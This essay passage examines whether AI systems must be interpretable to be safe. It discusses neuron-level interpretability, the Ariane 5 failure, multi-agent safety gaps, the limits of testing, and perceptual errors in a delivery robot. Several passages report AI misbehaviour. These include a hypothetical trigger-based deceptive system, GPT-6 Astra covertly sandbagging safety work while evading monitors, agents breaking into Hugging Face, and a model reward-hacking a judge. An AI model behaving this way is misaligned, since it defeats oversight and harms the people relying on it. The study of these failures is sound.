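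*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, gives firmer measurements. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised layers of another Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron studied. Given only that description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions. Their results fit with *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which found that neurons give as compact an account of a model's behaviour as features extracted by training a separate network.

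At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates a neuron and what it adds to a model's output. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In one of their examples, a neuron in a Llama model pushes the output towards the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and the other about who wrote one of the Gospels. The automatically written description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John, so someone who relied on that label wouldn't know what the neuron does to the output.

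If these findings hold up, unlabelled contents are a smaller obstacle than Byrnes and Wentworth assumed, because a network might come with millions of usable labels that nobody had to design. But each prediction uses many neurons at once, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that larger models use more. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep its error within the same 2.9% limit. The largest Gemma 3 model was cleaner than the smallest by one measure, since it needed 21.5% of its neurons rather than 37.9%. It still needed about twenty times as many neurons for each word or word fragment, so its individual predictions have far more parts to read.

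Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. That figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers can know the main function of most neurons without knowing how they work together.

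In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers originally hoped to predict harmful behaviour before it occurs. But a description that fits a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not fit in an unprecedented situation. The practical results so far are useful but modest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that suitably chosen neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviours in modified models.

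Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed mainly to fully understand models by breaking them into readable components. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards work that can help with safety within 18 months. It did so partly because safety work has become more urgent, as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

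### Why understanding the parts is not enough

Byrnes described to Mayer a failure in which the world model, the planner and the part that assigns values all work properly, but the complete system carries out a plan to wipe out humanity. Labeling every entry would not by itself rule this out, because the danger comes from what the parts do together.

Wentworth argues that interpretability does not compose, meaning that readable parts joined in a readable way do not necessarily make a readable whole. He understands how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write machine code for it, how to build a compiler for a language such as Python, and how to program and train a neural network in that language. He also knows how each of these layers connects to the next, yet he doesn't understand what goes on inside the trained network.

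Harmless parts don't guarantee a harmless system either. A transistor has no plans and can't deceive anyone, but people can build dangerous AI agents out of transistors if such agents are possible at all. Someone who inspected every logic gate while a malicious program was running would find each gate working normally. Wentworth was criticising proposals to divide a network into thousands of small circuits and give each to a different researcher, or to divide a hard problem into pieces small enough for people to supervise. Using more pieces shifts more of the difficulty to putting them back together.

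His example shows that a system can have understandable parts and connections without being understandable as a whole. Other systems built from the same kind of parts are understandable. For example, a pocket calculator also consists of transistors, and engineers can predict what it will do with any sum. The trained network is also a special case, because its billions of weights were learned from data. Each weight has a clear role in the arithmetic, but no programmer chose its value for a reason that others could look up.

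Supporters of dividing problems into pieces gave a similar answer. One wrote that people can choose to build a readable whole from readable parts, as they have with many complicated systems, but that no supporter believed readable parts guarantee one. On this view, the task is mostly engineering, and the serious worry is that unreadable systems of equal power may be easier to build. A sceptic questioned how well people understand those complicated systems. Engineers have a good general idea of how they work, but seldom know enough to give firm guarantees.

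Much depends on the interfaces between the parts. Another participant suggested that a fairly large collection of well-behaved parts could stay well behaved if the parts were truly modular and had few strange interactions, and Wentworth called this a good description of his view. He was much less hopeful about plans in which the parts communicate in ordinary language, because ordinary language leaves too much out. People rarely misunderstand each other about what "tree" means, but clients constantly fail to explain to a seller what they want. In the delivery robot, "0.5 kg" is a good interface entry, but "safe to push" would be a bad one because the perception module and the planner might apply different standards of safety.

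Safety engineers have methods for studying interactions directly. One of them, STPA, treats a system as a set of controllers, the processes they control and the feedback they receive. Analysts then ask how each controller could make the whole system unsafe. For the robot, they might ask what happens if the planner orders a push just after the perception module has lost sight of someone's legs, a question that would not come up from reading either module separately.

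### A rocket with readable software

Neural networks can't show how much trouble interactions cause on their own, because the contents of the networks are unknown too. The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 is a clearer example, since programmers had written every line of its software. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket swerved off course, broke up and exploded. An official inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions reconstructed what had happened.

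The rocket carried two identical inertial reference systems, one active and one backup, which measured its orientation and movement. The active unit sent its measurements to the main computer, which steered the rocket by turning the engine nozzles. The units' software came largely from the earlier Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

Part of that software aligned the unit before lift-off and had no purpose afterwards. On Ariane 4 it kept running for the first part of the flight so that engineers could restart a countdown quickly after a late interruption. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers left it in. During the flight, the code calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed, which then had to be converted to a 16-bit format with a maximum value of 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large and the conversion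 failed.

The programmers had identified seven conversions that might fail in this way and protected four of them. They judged that the values in the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, and left those conversions unprotected, partly to save processing time. The judgment was correct for Ariane 4, but the specification for the reused units did not include Ariane 5's flight path, so nothing in it prompted anyone to repeat the calculation.

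When an error occurred, the software was supposed to report the failure and shut the unit down. This is sensible if the cause is a random hardware fault, since the backup can take over. But the backup was running the same program on the same flight and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent the main computer a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data showing that the rocket was far off course. It ordered a drastic correction for a deviation that didn't exist. The rocket turned so sharply that air pressure began to tear off its boosters, and it destroyed itself.

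Each piece of this behaviour has a reasonable explanation in its original setting. The problems were an assumption about speed that no longer held and an interface that let one module read another's error report as input. It was also a failure of grounding, because the number that the main computer used as the rocket's orientation represented something else.

Readable code helped the investigators, who published their explanation within about seven weeks. It could also have helped before the accident if someone had tested the units with Ariane 5's expected flight path. The engineers tested the complete flight control system with simulated outputs in place of the real units, so the faulty interaction could not appear. The accident supports Wentworth's "not necessarily", but it doesn't suggest that better tests of the whole system would have missed the fault.

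### Teams of well-behaved agents

Researchers can measure how much a whole typically differs from its parts by giving the same job to one language-model agent and to a team of identical ones. A single accident can't show this. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models. The agents are opaque inside, so the study is about whether good behaviour carries over from parts to wholes, and only indirectly about interpretability. But the agents' interfaces were easy to read, since they consisted of written instructions and files in a shared folder.

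In the main comparison, one agent acted as project manager and divided a programming job into eight modules. It gave each module to a different programmer agent, and the programmers had no way to message one another. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so a program that treated a share $p$ of the patients would have an average cost of

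$$500 + 3500\,p \ \text{dollars}$$

Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the business goal limits $p$ to one seventh, or 14 patients. A program that stayed within the budget could catch at most half the cases, and one that caught 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how to balance them.

The second job, a program for recommending news articles, involved the same kind of trade-off, between the share of misinformation and the number of views. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran about 30 trials for each model and arrangement. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between a team's average safety score and a single agent's.

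| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. Testing it alone, or in a team on the news job, would have given no warning of how many sepsis cases a team's program would miss.

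To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had done three things: run the complete sepsis program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on average. When the researchers controlled for the three behaviours, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent attended to its own module and none took responsibility for the safety of the finished program.

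This explanation is plausible but not certain. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to quote evidence for them. On the news job, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Some of the difference may also come from teams giving the budget more weight, since neither a team nor a single agent could meet both goals.

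Having agents review one another's modules often failed to close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety often failed too. The best remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with permission to change any module, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. On the sepsis job, this brought teams of every model back into the range of single agents. On the news job, it left a gap of 8 points for Opus 4.6 and only a few points for the others.

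The results were similar when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, though the gap was clear mainly for Opus 4.1. All the models came from one company, and other companies' models might divide responsibility differently.

The right remedy also seems to depend on how the agents interact. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), each agent worked for a different simulated user and had to share something with the others, such as a budget or a group food order. The study included models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving every user. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. A software rule that stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with the food orders.

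## The argument that an opaque system need not be dangerous

Readable modules can leave their makers unable to predict what the whole system will do. Whether this makes the system dangerous is a separate matter, and the argument that it need not can be put in three premises:

1. How dangerous a system is depends on what it does and what it can reach, not on who understands it.
2. Understanding is only one source of assurance. People can also limit a system's actions, test it, rely on its track record or put bounds on its behaviour.
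3. Builders can design a system so that these other sources are enough.

The conclusion is that opacity alone does not make a system dangerous.

On a weak reading, this means only that some opaque systems are safe, such as the toy car steered by an unreadable network. The first premise establishes that, and hardly anyone denies it. On a stronger reading, it also means that people can have good grounds for believing a particular opaque system is safe. Someone deciding whether to switch the system on needs to know this, and establishing it requires all three premises.

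### Whether ignorance can make a system dangerous

Suppose two offices own identical delivery robots whose perception networks make more mistakes in dim light. One owner knows this and parks the robot at dusk, while the other doesn't know and runs it all night. The second robot is more dangerous because its owner unknowingly uses it in worse conditions. So the premise that danger doesn't depend on understanding holds only if the conditions of use stay fixed, and in practice people choose those conditions according to what they know.

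People also call things dangerous because of what they don't know about them. An unlabelled bottle in a garage may contain water or solvent. The missing label doesn't affect what the contents would do to someone who drank them, but a sensible person treats the bottle as dangerous until she knows what is in it. Similarly, an opaque system can be too risky to use on the available evidence, even if it would never in fact hurt anyone.

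Supporters of the argument can accept both points. The owner of the second robot could have found the problem with dim light by testing, without learning anything about the network's weights.

### What the other sources of assurance require

None of the alternatives works without knowledge, but the knowledge is mostly about the task and the surroundings.

| Source of assurance | What people need to know | How it can fail |
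|---|---|---|
| Limited actions | The worst that each permitted action can do | Permitted actions combine into a harmful one |
| Testing | Which conditions will occur in use | Use differs from the tests |
| Track record | Whether future use will resemble past use | The system moves to a new site or gets an update |
| Bounds on behaviour | Which behaviour would be harmful | The bound leaves out a harmful case |

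To cap the force of the delivery robot's motors, for instance, its makers need to know how hard a push must be to injure someone, but not how the robot recognises a box.

For systems with many more possible actions, a bound may depend on understanding the internals. Amodei argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that businesses keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work partly because a few mistakes could do great harm and nobody can fully set the limits on a model's behaviour. He expects better interpretability to make people much better at determining the range of possible errors. He also points out that the law requires explanations for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments. Testing could not provide these explanations, though the requirement concerns fairness to applicants more than physical safety.

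### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction $p$ of trials, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance that it passes all of $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians find a 95% upper bound on the failure rate by asking how large $p$ could be before a perfect record became less than 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

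After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.03%.

Whether that is good enough depends on how often the system acts and how bad a failure would be. If 200 delivery robots each meet 50 objects a day, the fleet has 10,000 encounters daily, so a failure rate of 0.03% would mean three failures a day. That may be tolerable if a failure means a dented carton. To lower the bound to one failure in 10 million encounters, the makers would need about 30 million trials without a failure, which would take the whole fleet more than eight years.

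The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If one encounter in 20,000 were with a person lying on the floor, and the robot pushed every such person but handled everything else perfectly, its overall failure rate would be 0.005%, well within the bound. There would be a 61% chance that 10,000 ordinary trials included nobody on the floor, and the robot would then have a perfect record.

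The makers could do much better by running 1,000 trials with lifelike dummies. If the robot passed them all, they could be fairly confident that it would push fewer than 0.3% of the people it found on the floor. Because such people are so rare, that is less than one push in about 6.7 million encounters. But someone has to think of this danger before the test, and the perception network has to respond to the dummies as it would to people, which is hard to confirm without knowing what it responds to.

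It is also easy to lose independence between runs. Ten thousand runs past the same carton in the same corridor provide little more evidence than one. When the makers retrain the network, the old record is evidence about the new network only to the extent that the two behave alike.

Some systems may also behave differently when they are being tested. In an extreme example from 2020, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan described a system that might behave well until it came across the factors of RSA-2048, a published number too large for anyone to factor at the time. No tester could then have shown the system those factors. Amodei argues that testers who look for deceit by interacting with a model are relying on behaviour that a deceptive model would falsify, and compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model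 had covertly done worse work on some safety research tasks, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

The delivery robot can't do any of this on purpose, because it has no representation of being tested and nothing to gain from passing. The statistics therefore mean roughly what they appear to mean. For a very capable system, they would bound the failure rate only in situations that the system can't tell apart from a test.

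### Medicines, people and SQLite

Defenders of opaque systems often point out that people already rely on things they don't understand. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't show how it relieves pain until 1971. Doctors still don't fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder, but they prescribe it because trials and decades of use have shown what it does at a given dose.

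This is good evidence that people can be confident something is safe without knowing how it works. But a drug is a fixed substance, patients' bodies work in broadly similar ways, and a pill doesn't act differently during a trial. Even with these advantages, testing can miss a condition that matters. Thalidomide was first sold in West Germany in 1957 as a remarkably safe sedative, and early tests did not reveal that it could harm unborn children. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects after their mothers took it during pregnancy.

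Other people are opaque too. A patient can't inspect her surgeon's neurons, and the surgeon couldn't fully explain them either. She relies on his training, his record in past operations and the hospital's supervision. She also relies, mostly without thinking about it, on people's long experience of how human beings behave and what usually goes wrong with them. An AI system may have unfamiliar weaknesses, and its owner can run thousands of copies that all share them, whereas a dangerous surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time.

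SQLite, a small database program built into most phones and web browsers, seems a closer comparison because it is software. Its developers maintain hundreds of times as much test code as program code, and hardly any of its users have read either. But the developers wrote the program line by line, and they can trace a fault to its source and correct it. Their tests also depend on the code being readable, since they aim to exercise every branch, meaning every point where the program can go one way or the other. A neural network has no comparable list of branches to test. Even SQLite's tests miss some faults. In 2024 Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google, found an exploitable memory error in a version that was about to be released. SQLite is weak evidence of how far testing alone can go, because its developers also understand the code.

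### Systems that have to work the first time

Aspirin, surgery and SQLite all improved through failures that people survived and learned from. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* denies that this will always be possible with AI. It argues that at least some aspects of a powerful system's design will have to rely on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt in the real world. If that is right, testing and a track record can't be enough for such a system, because failure would be unacceptable in the trials that matter most.

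A reply to the post disputed this with the example of the Wright brothers. Before they put an engine on an aeroplane, they tested more than 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and made over a thousand glides. They worked out how to steer by using gliders that flew well enough for the problem to appear, without first having a finished theory of flight. The reply also argued that neural networks are sturdier than critics think. Removing a few parts from an airliner may make it crash, whereas later parts of a network often compensate when researchers disable an earlier part.

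The same reply describes a training failure that bears on how much can be learned from cheap trials. Its author was training a language model using a second model as a judge, which answered yes-or-no questions about each text. The judge was more likely to answer "yes" if the text contained that word. The language model became slightly more agreeable, then began its sentences with "yes", and eventually wrote nothing else. The problem could be spotted without reading the weights, and averaging the trained weights with the original ones removed much of the damage. But the usual remedy is to stop training before the collapse, and the author points out that the resulting model looks normal even though the flaw has already influenced it.

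Small-scale trials can expose a fault in an opaque system and help people correct it, but a milder form of the fault may remain. How well the Wright brothers' method applies to AI depends on whether a powerful system's faults would already be visible in weaker ones. Filan doubted that developers could count on this, because however gradually they proceed, they will at some point use a system of a given power in a given field for the first time, and new problems might appear suddenly.

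### Filan and Shah on mechanistic understanding

Filan's remarks come from a written exchange in 2020 with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Filan had no favoured way of building a safe AI. He wanted developers to be able to examine whatever they had built and determine, before deployment, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. He thought training in simulated situations could not settle this, partly because the real world is hard to simulate and partly because a deployed system affects which situations it ends up in. He hoped instead for mechanistic transparency, which means understanding a system's internal structure well enough to know how it would behave on any input. Developers would then refuse to deploy any system they found dangerous.

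Shah agreed that developers need some way to predict a catastrophe before seeing one, and he thought it useful to analyse neural networks. But he doubted that mechanistic understanding would be what prevented a disaster, because it seemed so hard to achieve. He said that he didn't understand how a laptop works at that level, despite years of training in computer science. Engineers design laptops to be understandable and teachers have put great effort into explaining them, neither of which is true of neural networks.

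Filan replied that laptops are transparent enough to the companies that make them, because engineers only need to understand the intermediate parts and how these combine, not every logic gate, and different people can understand different parts. Shah dropped the example, saying he had only meant to convey how hard the task was.

The laptop analogy revealed a disagreement about modular design. If developers train small networks to do one job each, understand them, and then use them to build larger ones, they can come to know the result the way a manufacturer knows a laptop. Shah accepted this, but he thought that developers who built one module at a time would fall well behind those who trained everything together. His main criticisms concerned a different plan, in which developers train a whole network end to end, encourage it to form modules, and try to understand the modules afterwards.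 He compared that to a laptop that fell out of the sky before anyone had made one. A system that is interpretable by construction avoids most of this criticism but is harder to make competitive.

Shah also made a rough estimate of the cost of understanding a network after training:

| Item | Shah's figure |
|---|---|
| Training one image classifier | $50 |
| Work spent on understanding one | 10 person-years at $250,000 each, or $2.5 million |
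| Ratio | 50,000 to 1 |

He thought that counting the cost of collecting data might reduce the ratio tenfold, and that researchers' time and repeated training runs would each change it by a factor of two at most. With all three corrections applied in full, the ratio is still more than 1,000 to 1.

Filan answered that the first attempt had taught researchers what to look for, so later ones should be cheaper. He also argued that the ratio could fall as models grow. Studies of language models had found that prediction error fell roughly as $C^{-0.05}$ when training cost $C$ was the only limit, and as $N^{-0.08}$ when the number of parameters $N$ was. Setting the two equal, which Filan admitted might not be justified, gives

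$$C \propto N^{1.6}$$

A model with ten times as many parameters would then cost about 40 times as much to train. If the work of understanding it grew only in proportion to its parameters, the ratio of that work to training cost would fall to a quarter of its earlier value. Shah expected the work to grow faster than the parameter count, because interactions multiply and a very capable system may use concepts that people don't have.

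The figure of 50,000 is now mainly of historical interest. It describes a pioneering effort that people carried out mostly by hand, and AI agents have since written descriptions of neurons in bulk. But Filan was asking for much more than labelled neurons, and nobody has achieved that for a leading model.

Shah listed other ways the world might avoid a catastrophe, including laws against building powerful AI, more cautious researchers, systems confined so that they have no use for harmful plans, standard safety tests and better training methods. He found each more plausible than developers discovering the danger by mechanistic inspection. He still wanted more people to work on transparency, because he thought it would help with most of these alternatives. For example, a law could require it, and a demonstration that a model was deceptive would be more convincing if people could see the deception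 inside it. Filan accepted most of this, though he doubted that a law would rely on a method that barely worked or cost too much.

Shah's list supports the premise that understanding is only one source of assurance, but not the further premise that the other sources are enough, at least for very powerful systems. He compared the chances of several approaches and treated none as sufficient.

### Cognitive emulation

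Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) gives up on complete understanding and proposes understanding a system just well enough to limit it. The company, a small AI safety firm led by Connor Leahy, wanted to build "predictably boundable systems", and regarded this as much simpler than giving a powerful AI the right aims.

Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how. Its engineers would build a system from simpler components, use Magic only where they had no alternative, and record where they used it. The model for this was Rust, a programming language that guarantees ordinary code won't misuse memory. Programmers must mark any code that needs to go beyond this guarantee "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look.

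The components would reproduce the steps of human reasoning without copying the brain. In the company's example, such a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". This was meant to address the weakness in comparing AI with other people. Laws and institutions assume that everybody has roughly human abilities, so they could cope with an AI that provably stayed within that range. It would tend to fail in ways that people recognise. As a check, an organisation should be able to replace its human workers with these systems without behaving very differently.

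Conjecture acknowledged that some Magic would be unavoidable, that development would be slower, and that a careless or malicious user could still cause a disaster. It also acknowledged that the chess computer Deep Blue was a precedent against hand-built reasoning, since it needed a great deal of specialised human work and was far weaker than the later AlphaZero, which taught itself and was in some ways simpler. The company withheld most technical details because it feared that others would use them to build more powerful AI, so outsiders could not judge whether the bounds would hold.

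Critics on the alignment forums asked why a system held at human level would be any safer than a black box held at the same level. Leahy himself said in an interview that someone could probably make the system superhuman just by changing some variables, and "then you're screwed". The intended uses included running a company, a task so open-ended that it is hard to say what its bounds would be. One critic concluded that the system would have to stay locked away and would look, from outside, much like any other locked-away AI. Another complained that the work was useless to other researchers unless Conjecture succeeded spectacularly. Someone replied that an approach unlike everyone else's was worth having because there was no proven method.

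The criticism about changing variables seems the most serious because it concerns who enforces the bound. The delivery robot's motors can be physically unable to exceed a set force, but a limit set in software lasts only as long as the people who control the settings want it to.

By the end of 2024, cognitive emulation had become a more distant goal for Conjecture. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) placed it last of five phases, after new infrastructure and programming languages for controlling AI. The company's website used the name *Cognitive Emulation* for something more modest, workflows whose steps users can read and edit. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end, and he joined ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Conjecture does not seem to have publicly demonstrated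 a system with the kind of bound it had proposed.

### Amodei's case against ignorance

Amodei's 2025 essay is the best-known statement of the opposing view from inside the industry. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that they would be central to the economy and national security and act with great autonomy. He therefore considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

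This claim concerns total ignorance about very powerful systems, so it is narrower than a demand to understand every AI system completely. Amodei calls interpretability a matter of degree, in which every advance helps, and says in a footnote that it is not the only way to reduce risk. Someone could agree with all of this and still allow the delivery robot to operate in the corridor without fully understanding it.

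He reasoned that people can't predict harmful behaviour, and so can't rule it out, if they don't know what produces it. Opacity also makes it hard to prove that a danger exists. When he wrote, there was no solid evidence from real use that models deceived people or sought power, and he sympathised both with those who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who found them laughable. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of conclusive evidence. That expectation is now partly out of date, because when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, their actions were evidence of dangerous behaviour regardless of what was happening inside the models.

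Amodei hoped for something like a medical scan that could detect a wide range of problems with high probability. He wanted developers to keep it separate from training, because a model trained to produce good scans might learn to do so while still having problems. As early evidence, he described an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that the tools can help investigators find a fault they know exists, which is easier than certifying that a model has no serious faults.

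In the essay, Amodei bet strongly that reliable scans would arrive within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. If powerful systems arrive first, developers will have to rely on tests, monitoring and limits on what the systems can do, or wait for the scans.

In 2025 Amodei thought waiting was close to impossible. He compared slowing AI development to stopping a freight train with a toe. He hoped that restrictions on chip exports would give democratic countries a lead, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. By September 2026 he was calling for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call, according to IBTimes UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026), though critics doubted that the industry would adopt broader safety measures.

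## How a perceptual error leads to unexpected behaviour

Amodei wrote mainly about very capable models that might deceive people or seek power. The argument from perceptual error applies to much simpler machines, because a perceptual error can cause unexpected behaviour without a hidden aim or a bug in the code.

When the perception module outputs a false statement, the world model stores it, which makes the model false too. The planner then finds the action that would be best if the world model were true. The motors carry out that action in the real world, where it may be a bad one.

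Safety engineers have long described accidents in which a perceptual error leads to unexpected behaviour. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, treat every controller, human or automatic, as acting on a "process model", its stored beliefs about whatever it controls. If a controller believes a car is in Park when it is in Reverse, correct decision rules can produce an unsafe command. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes the same kind of error in a spacecraft whose computer wrongly registered a landing and switched off the thrusters in the air. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise although no part has broken down, including those caused by a vehicle's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly.

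Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, divide the chain more finely. Slightly simplified, it is

$$r \to \Delta z \to \Delta p \to \Delta \hat J \to \Delta\,\mathrm{rank} \to \Delta a \to H$$

where $r$ is the source of the error, $z$ the system's internal state, $p$ its predictions, $\hat J$ the estimated safety cost of each plan, $\mathrm{rank}$ the order in which the planner places the plans, $a$ the action and $H$ the harm. The symbol $\Delta$ means a change from what the value would otherwise have been. An error can die out at any arrow. For instance, a changed prediction may leave the order of the plans as it was.

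### A person under a coat

This example uses invented figures for the delivery robot. Everything it finds on the floor is either a bag or a person, and 2% of these objects are people. That is far too many for a real office, but if people were rarer, a proportionally higher figure for harm would give much the same results. In the makers' tests, the perception module output "bag" for 99% of bags. We assume that it also did so for 10% of people, such as someone curled up under a coat.

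A crude world model would store the label as a fact. A more careful one treats it as evidence and works out how likely each possibility is, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(s \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(o \mid s')\,P(s')}$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, $o$ is the output of the perception module, and $P(s)$ is how likely the state was before the robot looked. After the label "bag", the chance that the object is a person is

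$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.10}{0.02 \times 0.10 + 0.98 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.0020}{0.9722} \approx 0.2\%$$

The planner then picks the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the cost in each possible state weighted by how likely that state is:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_s P(s \mid o)\, C(s,a)$$

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for pushing a person, zero for pushing a bag, and 5 for the delay of driving round. Given the label, the chance of a person is about 0.21%, so the expected penalty for pushing is about 2.1 and the robot pushes. If the robot had not looked, and so had no label, the chance of a person would have been 2% and the expected penalty for pushing 20, so it would have driven round.

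One evening half the lights are off, and in dim light the perception module calls 60% of people bags. The true chance of a person after the label "bag" is now

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.60}{0.02 \times 0.60 + 0.98 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.0120}{0.9822} \approx 1.2\%$$

In dim light, pushing has an expected cost of about 12, so the robot should go round. But its world model still contains the 10% error rate from the makers' tests, so the planner again calculates a cost of 2.1 and the robot pushes. Among 10,000 objects there would be 200 people, of whom the robot would push 20 in good light and 120 in dim light.

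Every module executed its code correctly. The perception network produced the labels that its weights produce in dim light, the world model applied Bayes' rule correctly, and the planner chose the lower of two numbers. The 10% figure was correct for the conditions it came from, as was the assumption about speed in the Ariane software.

The makers would have trouble spotting the problem from the labels. Overall accuracy falls only from 98.8% to 97.8%, because bags are much more common than people. But the actual harm from pushing rises about sixfold. Someone who compared 50 of the evening's "bag" labels with photographs would be slightly more likely than not to find no mistakes.

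The example also contains two separate errors. The robot mislabels a particular person, and the 10% figure in its world model makes it rely too much on its labels. Correcting that figure would be enough to change the robot's behaviour, even if the camera got no better. If the world model used 60% in dim light, the robot would go round every object it found.

### Other ways to get the corridor wrong

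Perceptual errors include more than wrong labels. *EMPERROR* (2024), a study of self-driving systems that pair an object detector with a planner, lists missed objects, detections of objects that aren't there, and wrong values for an object's position or size. A system that tracks relations between objects can also get the relations wrong, and one with a memory can keep using a statement that is no longer true.

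| Error | In the corridor | In the world model | Likely action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | A person on the floor | Clear floor | Drives on at normal speed |
| Phantom object | A patch of sunlight | A person | Goes round, losing time |
| Wrong label | A person under a coat | A bag | Pushes |
| Wrong value | A bag right beside a glass door | The same bag, a metre from the door | Pushes the bag into the glass |
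| Wrong relation | A bag with its strap round a sleeper's arm | A bag and a person, not connected | Pushes the bag and drags the arm |
| Stale entry | A person who has just sat down | Clear floor | Drives on at normal speed |

A missed object can be worse than a wrong label. After a wrong label, a world model that tracks uncertainty still includes a 0.2% chance that the bag is a person, and a high enough penalty for harm would make the robot go round it. If perception misses the object, the world model has no entry for it, so the planner never compares pushing it with going round it.

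Wrong relations pose another problem, because each label may be correct by itself. The perception module correctly labels the object as a bag and the sleeper as a person, so it would get a perfect score on a test that checked each label separately.

Errors in memory can outlast their causes. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mobile robot whose camera mount shifts after a knock. The robot then places an obstacle farther from its path than it really is, so the planner picks a route with too little clearance. As the robot turns to follow the route, the obstacle leaves the camera's view. The planner keeps using the old, wrong position because the turn has removed the view that might have corrected it. A collision monitor that uses the same estimate may also approve the route.

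A memory can also become false without any mistake in perception. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, a robot correctly observes that a corridor is clear and sets off, but a person then steps into it. Wang and colleagues separate this failure from a late sensor reading because fixing a late reading requires a faster sensor connection, while fixing an outdated memory requires a rule for when to discard old entries. They found little research that follows a long-lived memory error through to its effects in a system in real use.

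Taking more photographs does not always correct a perceptual error. Suppose the robot photographs the coat three times, gets "bag" each time, and treats the labels as independent. By Bayes' rule, its estimate of the chance of a person drops to about one in 48,000. But if the coat or the dim light caused the first wrong label, it will probably cause the next two as well. The second and third photographs then add almost no information, and the true chance in dim light is still about one in 82. The robot's arithmetic is correct, but its assumption of independence makes it underestimate the chance of a person by a factor of nearly 600.

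### What an engineer can see in the log

A false entry in the robot's log can look exactly like a true one. The robot might log the person under the coat as a "bag" two metres away that weighs four kilograms, and a real bag could have produced the same entry.

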